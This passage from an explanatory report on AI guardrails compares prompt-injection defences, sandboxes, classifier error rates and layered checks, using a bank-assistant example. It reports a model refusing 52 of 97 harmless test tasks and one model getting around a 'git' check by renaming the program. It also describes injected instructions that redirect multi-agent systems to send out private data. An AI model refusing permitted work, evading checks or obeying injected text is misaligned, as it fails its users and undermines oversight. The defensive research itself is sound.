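An origin check needs a list of trusted sources, which is hard to write for an agent with an open-ended task. LlamaFirewall instead uses models to check whether something has gone wrong. PromptGuard 2 scans what the user and the tools send to the agent. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to compare the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's request. In the bank example, it would compare the user's request to pay Anna 85 euros with the agent's plan to pay a stranger 850.

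Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that researchers can run with or without injected instructions.

| Checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 more than halved the number of successful attacks with almost no downside. Adding AlignmentCheck stopped most of the rest, but the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than they did without any checks. AlignmentCheck is also much slower than PromptGuard 2.

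These results probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers ran the checks on stored transcripts from ten models, all with the same style of attack, so attackers had no chance to adapt. They also counted an attack as stopped if a check flagged the transcript at any point. This apparently includes alarms raised after the harmful call, when a bank transfer, for example, would already have gone through.

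### AgentSpec: written rules

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In an example from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son. Before every transfer, a rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Rules can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

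The researchers tested the rules on a simulated household robot with ten types of hazard. One rule stops the robot from pouring a liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent with the rules. Checking the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds, while an average task took about ten seconds.

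Wang and colleagues also gave an agent risky programming instructions and report that their rules caught more than 90 per cent of the unsafe programs. By their published counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The higher figure presumably leaves out two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they judged them harmless, which means more than one alarm in six was false.

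The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. A bank, for example, has no such list of next year's frauds. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the examples, and these caught 87 per cent of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

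Several systems from 2026 extend this approach:

- *ActGov* (2026) restricts an agent to the tools that its task needs before checking each call against further rules. It uses a language model only for narrow questions, such as where an argument came from, and leaves the decision to code.
- *TraceGrant* (2026) keeps a record of what the agent still has to do and how much of its budget remains.
- *ToolGuardian* (2026) looks at combinations, so it can refuse a network connection after the agent has read sensitive files, even if it would allow either action alone.

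AgentCap also adjusts an agent's rights to its recent behaviour. Each agent has a trust score t, which starts at 0.8. A refused or abnormal call lowers the score, and a normal one raises it slightly:

t′ = 0.7t after a refused or abnormal call
t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t) after a normal call

Three bad calls in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses the right to change anything after the second and all its rights after the third. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a transfer. After a single false alarm, an agent that was at its starting score would need 79 normal calls before it could make another transfer.

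Suresh and Gao report that no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 with AgentCap on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another set of attacks on agents. Each result comes from a single run.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't try to recognise attacks. It makes sure that the model choosing the actions never reads text from strangers. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models:

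1. The planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that contains every step.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns data, the interpreter stores it in a variable that the planning model can't see.
3. If a step requires reading the data, for example to find an amount in an email, a second model does this. It can return a value but can't call any tools.
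4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and can check it against a policy before every tool call.

In the bank example, the program would fetch the balance, compare it with 85 and pay Anna. The stranger's text can't add a transfer because the program is already complete when the text arrives.

The text can still affect the values. If the plan is to read an invoice and pay the account it names, an attacker who alters the invoice gets the money without changing any step. The policies in step 4 are supposed to prevent this, so CaMeL also needs to check where values come from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) identifies a gap in this tracking. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a document contains a certain word. If the word is missing, "no" still depends on the document, but CaMeL keeps labeling it as trusted.

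Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness that arises when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. A database agent fetches the applicants' data, which contains a hidden instruction to email everything to an outside address. The coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treats that request as coming from its user, so it adds the email to its plan. CaMeL protected each agent on its own, but the text became trusted when one agent passed it to the next.

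Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each model and no policies on values:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
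|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to choose its steps before seeing any data. If a customer writes, "Find out why my rent payment failed and fix it", the right step depends on what is in the records. Stronger models lose fewer tasks, probably because they write programs that anticipate more possibilities. Fable 5, by contrast, scored low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have done so because it recognised the test as one about attacks. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1 per cent without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with either version.

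GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented nothing in this test and reduced the share of tasks the model completed by 13 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the attacks in AgentDojo are fixed, and that people who adapted their attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model. The case for CaMeL is therefore that its protection doesn't depend on how cleverly an attack is worded. That protection is probably worth losing a seventh of the completed tasks if the agent can transfer money, but hardly if it only sorts email.

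Another design, FIDES, also labels data by origin. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a "modest loss in utility" for it on AgentDojo.

The figures for LlamaFirewall, AgentSpec and CaMeL come from different tests, so they don't show which is best. The choice depends more on what the developer knows in advance. Written rules suit the bank's transfers because the bank can specify what a proper transfer looks like. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps can be planned from the request. When an agent researches a subject on the open web, nobody can list the proper actions or plan the steps beforehand, so a classifier may be the only one of the three that leaves the agent useful.

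### Permissions and sandboxes

Some limits work without interpreting anything. If the assistant's credentials allow it to read accounts but not to make transfers, the payment system rejects every transfer, however persuasive the text that led to it. A sandbox similarly restricts the files and network addresses a running program can reach. Mythos 5 got around a check on the word "git" by giving the program another name, which would not have worked in a sandbox that didn't contain git.

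This makes permissions and sandboxes a good foundation for the other checks. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that combines the two. Its permission policy allows each tool call, refuses it or refers it to the user, and its sandbox restricts sensitive operations such as running commands. Fixed safety rules come before all others, so a user who broadly allows file access can't accidentally override them.

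But these limits can't block bad uses of an action while allowing good ones. In Tallam and Miller's example, an agent in a sandbox that allows email can still send confidential data to an attacker in an ordinary message. The bank's assistant needs the right to make transfers, so permissions alone can't stop the payment to the stranger.

They also protect only as well as someone has configured them. Developers often grant too much access because they don't know which calls an agent will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises the common practice of approving a whole tool or account before the work begins. Narrow policies are hard to get right too. Suresh and Gao built a program that looks for contradictions in AgentCap policies, and it found a permission in their banking policy that no agent could have obtained. That mistake would have blocked legitimate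 work, which users tend to report, whereas an overly broad permission causes no complaints until someone exploits it.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Before the bank relies on a sandbox, an engineer should try from inside it to open the connections it is supposed to block, and repeat the test after every configuration change.

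## Errors, costs and what several layers can guarantee

Suppose the bank's assistant handles a million requests a month, and 100 of them ask for help with fraud. A check catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2 per cent of the requests it flags are harmful.

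### False alarms when violations are rare

The share of requests that are harmful is called the base rate. With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If the bank reduces F to 0.05 per cent, the check raises about 600 alarms and 17 per cent of them are correct. Improving recall hardly helps, because a check that caught every harmful request would add only one correct alarm.

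Test scores usually hide this problem because most test sets contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. The check with the 0.5 per cent false positive rate would have an F1 score of 99.2 per cent on a balanced set, but its score on the bank's traffic is 3.8 per cent.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the application does with flagged requests. If it blocks them all, it turns away about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one, or five at the lower false positive rate. Blocking is then worthwhile only if letting one harmful request through is worse than that many wrongful refusals. Helping with a weapon is easily worse than 50 wrongful refusals, but telling a rude joke is probably not worse than even five.

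A fallback makes each false alarm less harmful because the customer still gets an answer. The bank can then accept more false alarms, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with deliberately strict classifiers.

Human review takes up bank employees' time instead. At two minutes per alarm, 5,100 alarms take 170 hours a month, roughly one full-time job, while 600 take 20 hours. An employee who sees 50 harmless cases for every harmful one may also stop reading carefully.

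The bank can make review more productive by looking at accounts instead of single requests. If false alarms were independent, only about one in 7,500 customers who each sent 20 harmless requests would trigger three or more. But false alarms cluster, because a customer who works in fraud prevention, for example, may trigger the check every time. An employee can recognise such a customer once and exempt the account.

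### Safety, usefulness and speed

Kumar and colleagues propose a "no free lunch" hypothesis for guardrails, which holds that any attempt to block more harmful content will make answers less useful, cause more false positives or add delay. They tested 22 configurations: five guardrails that they list as open-source, five commercial services, and four general-purpose language models with three different moderation prompts each. Their datasets include five of attacks and five of harmless requests. The table gives F1 scores on four of these, with the average delay on the attacks.

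| Guardrail | SAGE (attacks) | Long attack prompts | PHTest (harmless, but looks harmful) | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts (harmless) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.0% | 77.3% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 92.2% | 81.9% | 93.8% | 11.2% | 0.20 s |
| Guardrails AI | 60.0% | 71.0% | 91.7% | 77.7% | 0.35 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 90.4% | 100% | 92.0% | 99.3% | 0.05 s |
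| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple prompt | 98.2% | 54.6% | 87.3% | 99.0% | 2.20 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning prompt | 98.6% | 76.9% | 85.7% | 97.2% | 8.59 s |

Azure's service scored almost perfectly on harmless requests but failed on SAGE, the same pattern a filter that never flagged anything would produce. Amazon's service caught most attacks but did badly on a public collection of ready-made ChatGPT prompts. Many of those prompts tell the model to play a role, as jailbreaks often do, which may explain the errors. Having Claude reason first helped a great deal with long attacks but very little on SAGE, and it almost quadrupled the delay.

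These results illustrate the trade-off but don't show that it is necessary. Enkrypt AI's service scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten datasets and took about a seventh of the time, so a developer who switched would gain on both measures. The trade-off is strict only for a single classifier with an adjustable threshold, because lowering the threshold can add alarms but not remove them. It also applies in practice to a developer who already has the best guardrail available. Better guardrails ease the trade-off, as Anthropic's did when they came to use less compute and refuse fewer requests.

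The comparison has a conflict of interest because it includes a commercial service and a detector from the researchers' company, Enkrypt AI. Several of the researchers also created SAGE, and the team assembled the set of long prompts on which the company's service scored 100 per cent. A buyer should treat the ranking as a vendor's claim. The difference in delay between small classifiers and reasoning models is more believable because it is large and follows from how much text each generates.

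Newer guards that reason still take seconds. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 7.45 seconds in one comparison for a guard with 4 billion parameters, again in its developers' own test. They also trained the guard to decide when to reason, and report that it was as accurate as when it always reasoned, though it reasoned in only about a third of cases. The bank could accept a delay of several seconds for an overnight email, but hardly for every message in a chat.

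### Tests by outsiders

At the Illinois Institute of Technology, Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave general-purpose models and dedicated guards the same items from seven public test sets, about 200 from each and half of them harmful. The general-purpose models made very different kinds of mistakes:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
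| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

The six main general-purpose models flagged an average of 32.9 per cent of the harmless items, and all four dedicated guards flagged a smaller share. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

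The bank can't put these false positive rates straight into the base-rate formula. Some of the test sets consist of harmless items written to look harmful, and ordinary questions about savings accounts would trigger far fewer alarms. The rates are more useful for comparing models, for which Hu gives a formula:

cost = (1 − π)F + πλM

M is the share of harmful items the check misses, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. By this formula, OLMo does best when at most 5 per cent of the traffic is harmful and λ is 1. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful and OLMo's error rates are the same as in the test, a miss would have to be about 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm before using OLMo was better than having no check.

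Hu also tested whether a model's confidence can be used to choose which verdicts a person should review. When the least confident half went to a reviewer, Qwen 2.5 32B's error rate fell from 13.6 per cent overall to 4.4 per cent on the remaining half. OLMo's fell only from about 32 to 25 per cent, because it was often confident when it was wrong. All six models were overconfident. Dividing each model's scores by a suitable constant made the confidence figures much more accurate, but it didn't change the verdicts or their ranking by confidence, so it wouldn't help the bank choose which cases to review.

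Small details of the set-up also affected the results. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of 12 tests. The study covers only single messages in English, and most of its models date from 2024.

*TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guards, found the opposite problem in the ShieldGemma models, which flagged harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. The two studies used different material and probably different settings, so both results could be right. A guard's error rates on one test may not even predict which kind of error it will make more often on another.

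Public test sets can also overstate a guard's accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with accuracy on 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 91 to 34 per cent, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by 6.3 percentage points. A sample of 145 gives a margin of error of about eight points, so chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall. Its training data may have included prompts similar to the public ones, or the new prompts may have been harder for it.

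Even without new attacks, a guard often does worse on material from a different source than its training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small guard that scored an F1 of 87.5 per cent on test data from the same collection as its training data, but 79 and 70 per cent on two other collections. Because they were testing their own model, the decline is more convincing than the high score. Meta's PromptGuard 2, which looks for explicit jailbreak techniques, scored 8.5 per cent on the first collection, presumably because most of the harmful prompts in that collection are undisguised requests.

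Subject matter has a similar effect. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains and found that each did better in some domains than others. Wording can also mislead guards, and *Omni-UBench* (2026) finds this even in those that handle text, images and audio. The bank's best test is therefore a few hundred of its own conversations, labelled by its own staff and kept out of anyone's training data.

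### Languages other than English

An assistant such as bunq's, which works in 38 languages, also needs checks that work in 38 languages. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, measured the gap with a collection of about 266,000 prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. They report the share of harmful prompts that each guard detected:

| Guard | English | All languages, direct requests | All languages, jailbreaks |
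|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59% | 50% | 41% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60% | 29% | 22% |

The two guards look equally good in an English-only test, but OpenAI Moderation missed 71 per cent of the multilingual requests and Llama Guard missed half. The bank would not have known which to choose without testing them in the languages its customers use.

Shan and Yang adapted a Southeast Asian language model into a guard, which detected 97 per cent. They tested it on their own dataset, on which they had also trained it, so the figure probably overstates how well the guard would do elsewhere. Their stronger evidence is that the underlying model's F1 score rose from only 26 per cent before this training to 98 per cent after it, so understanding a language is evidently not enough to apply a safety policy in it.

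A bank could also translate each message into English before checking it, but this adds delay, and the translation may lose the slang or allusion that made the message harmful. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) argues for evaluating guardrails separately for each language and context. The bank would then report a miss rate for Lao or Estonian even if only a few hundred customers write in that language, because an attacker can choose which language to use.

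### The argument for layers

Developers often respond to imperfect checks by combining several. The usual argument is:

1. Every layer misses some violations.
2. A violation gets through only if every layer misses it.
3. The layers' misses are independent of one another.
4. The share that gets through is therefore the product of the layers' miss rates, which quickly becomes very small.

Every layer misses some violations. A violation has to get past all of them only if each layer checks every request for that violation and can block it alone. A jailbreak detector and a card-number pattern, for example, aren't two layers against investment advice, because neither checks for it. In a cascade, the second check, which takes more compute, doesn't run on anything the first has passed, so it can't catch what the first missed.

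Independence is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless requests. If their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of violations get past all three. If they all miss the same cases, 10 per cent still get through. False alarms accumulate in the meantime, to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, if they are independent too. On the bank's million requests, this gives:

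| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 10,000 |
| Three independent checks, any of which can block | 99.9 | 29,700 |
| Three independent checks, two of which must agree | 97 | 300 |
| Three checks that always make the same mistakes | 90 | 10,000 |

If any one check can block a request, the bank stops about ten more harmful requests but gets nearly 20,000 more false alarms. Requiring two checks to agree stops more harmful requests than a single check and raises fewer false alarms, though the bank still has to run more checks. Voting gets much less attention than adding filters, but its benefit also depends on the checks making their errors independently.

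Real checks make mistakes that partly overlap. Suppose 5 per cent of violations are so well disguised that every check misses them, and the checks miss the others independently. If each check misses 10 per cent of all violations, just over 5 per cent will still get past three checks. Adding more checks would make almost no difference. Attackers will look for these disguised violations, which can therefore become a larger share of the traffic after launch.

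### What ties layers together

Alignment training and the system prompt work through the same weights. A jailbreak that gets the model to ignore its rules may defeat both at once, so they are closer to one layer than two. A classifier with its own weights is more independent, and a payment limit in a bank's code is more independent still, because it doesn't read the text.

Separate classifiers can still share weaknesses because many are built from the same few base models and trained on the same public datasets. For example, Islam and Surdeanu note that the guard GuardReasoner was trained on a mixture that included all three of their test datasets. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) raises a similar concern about using language models as judges, since a judge may draw the line between safe and unsafe in the same place as the model it assesses. Checks that examine different things seem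 to share fewer weaknesses, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they paired a probe with a separate classifier.

A single feature of the input can also disturb several layers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests guards that see retrieved documents alongside the text they have to judge. Adding the documents changed 3 to 24 per cent of verdicts on users' requests and 5 to 15 per cent of verdicts on answers. Most changes were from right to wrong. The study reports the two checks separately, so it doesn't show whether both failed on the same conversations. A foreign language or encoded text could likewise weaken the input and output checks at the same time.

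The bank can measure whether the layers' misses are independent by running every layer on the same 1,000 labelled violations, including those an earlier layer blocks. If three layers each miss 100 and their misses are independent, about one violation should get past all three. If 40 do, employees should read those 40 and find out what they have in common. That will usually be more useful than buying another general-purpose filter.

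### Limits on perfect filtering

Theoretical work suggests that a perfect filter for a general-purpose model cannot be built. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues argue that whether an output has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly in every case. Their argument assumes a model that can follow arbitrary instructions about how to express its output. They add that a user may be able to assemble something forbidden from answers that are each permissible, so even a filter that classified every single answer correctly would not be enough.

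Ball and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They show that for some models, no efficient prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identify a setting in which filtering outputs is intractable. Their proofs rely on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard to solve with limited computing power. The argument depends on the filter having less computing power than the model, which is true in most applications because developers want checks to cost much less to run than the model.

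These worst-case results show that some inputs will defeat a filter, but not that such inputs are common or that an ordinary fraudster could find one. They apply only to filters that let harmless requests through, since a filter that blocked everything would also block every attack. They also apply only to judgments about open-ended meaning, so the bank can still check exactly whether a transfer exceeds 1,000 euros or goes to a saved payee. Even with these limits, the results mean that a developer shouldn't promise that a text filter will stop every determined attacker.

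### Making misuse slow and costly

Defenders of filters reply that filters were never meant to be perfect. A filter is useful if an attacker needs so many attempts that someone notices, just as a burglar alarm is useful if it gives the police time to arrive.

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack their rebuilt version of the 2025 classifiers. The red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight forbidden questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Against the final system, they made about 114 attempts an hour and needed 30 hours to find its only serious vulnerability, which would mean around 3,400 attempts. At a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, an ordinary user who sent 3,400 requests would trigger about two alarms. An attacker would probably trigger many more, so the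 account would stand out.

The reply depends on several conditions. Someone has to look at the alarms and be able to close the account. An attacker who spreads attempts over hundreds of accounts is harder to notice. Once a method works, its inventor can publish it, and the next person needs minutes instead of days. Most importantly, the harm has to require repeated success. Delay is a good defence against a gang that wants the assistant to write thousands of phishing messages, but a poor one if a single answer would reveal another customer's address to a stalker. In that case, the bank should keep the address out of the model's input.

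### False confidence

A guardrail can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. A manager who sees that an assistant has a filter may approve a riskier use, cut back on testing or give an agent wider permissions. The studies here measured guards, not the people who rely on them, so they don't show how often this happens. Their results do show how easily someone could be misled. A developer who had read only that Qwen3Guard was 91 per cent accurate on public prompts, for example, would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the new ones. *UniGuard* (2026) cautions that its strong results are not "a guarantee of safety in arbitrary future deployments".

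The usual statistics make the problem worse by hiding both kinds of error. A monthly total of "5,100 threats blocked" looks impressive, although about 5,000 of those were harmless requests from customers. The log also doesn't record violations that every check missed, so a filter that catches nothing makes it look as if there were no violations.

The objection is about how companies report on guardrails, so removing the filter wouldn't solve it. Measurement after deployment can answer part of it. False alarms are fairly easy to measure because employees can read a few hundred flagged requests and count the harmless ones.

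Misses are much harder to measure. If employees read 10,000 answers that passed the checks and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Over a million requests, that would allow 300 violations, three times the number of harmful requests the bank receives. Random sampling therefore can't confirm that a check works well against something so rare. Employees can find more misses by reading answers that scored just below the threshold, customers' complaints, and conversations that a slower, more accurate check flagged overnight.

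Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a miss. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the correlation between two AI judges was 0.99 on how often models refused harmless requests, but only 0.36 on whether borderline answers were harmful. The bank needs a written policy with worked examples before it can rely on its miss rate.

The bank can measure the miss rate most directly by sending known violations through the live application from test accounts. With 1,000 test violations, it can estimate a miss rate of 10 per cent to within about two percentage points. It should write new test violations regularly, include every language it serves, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates the model or the guard. The monthly report can then show the share of test violations that got through alongside the number of requests blocked.
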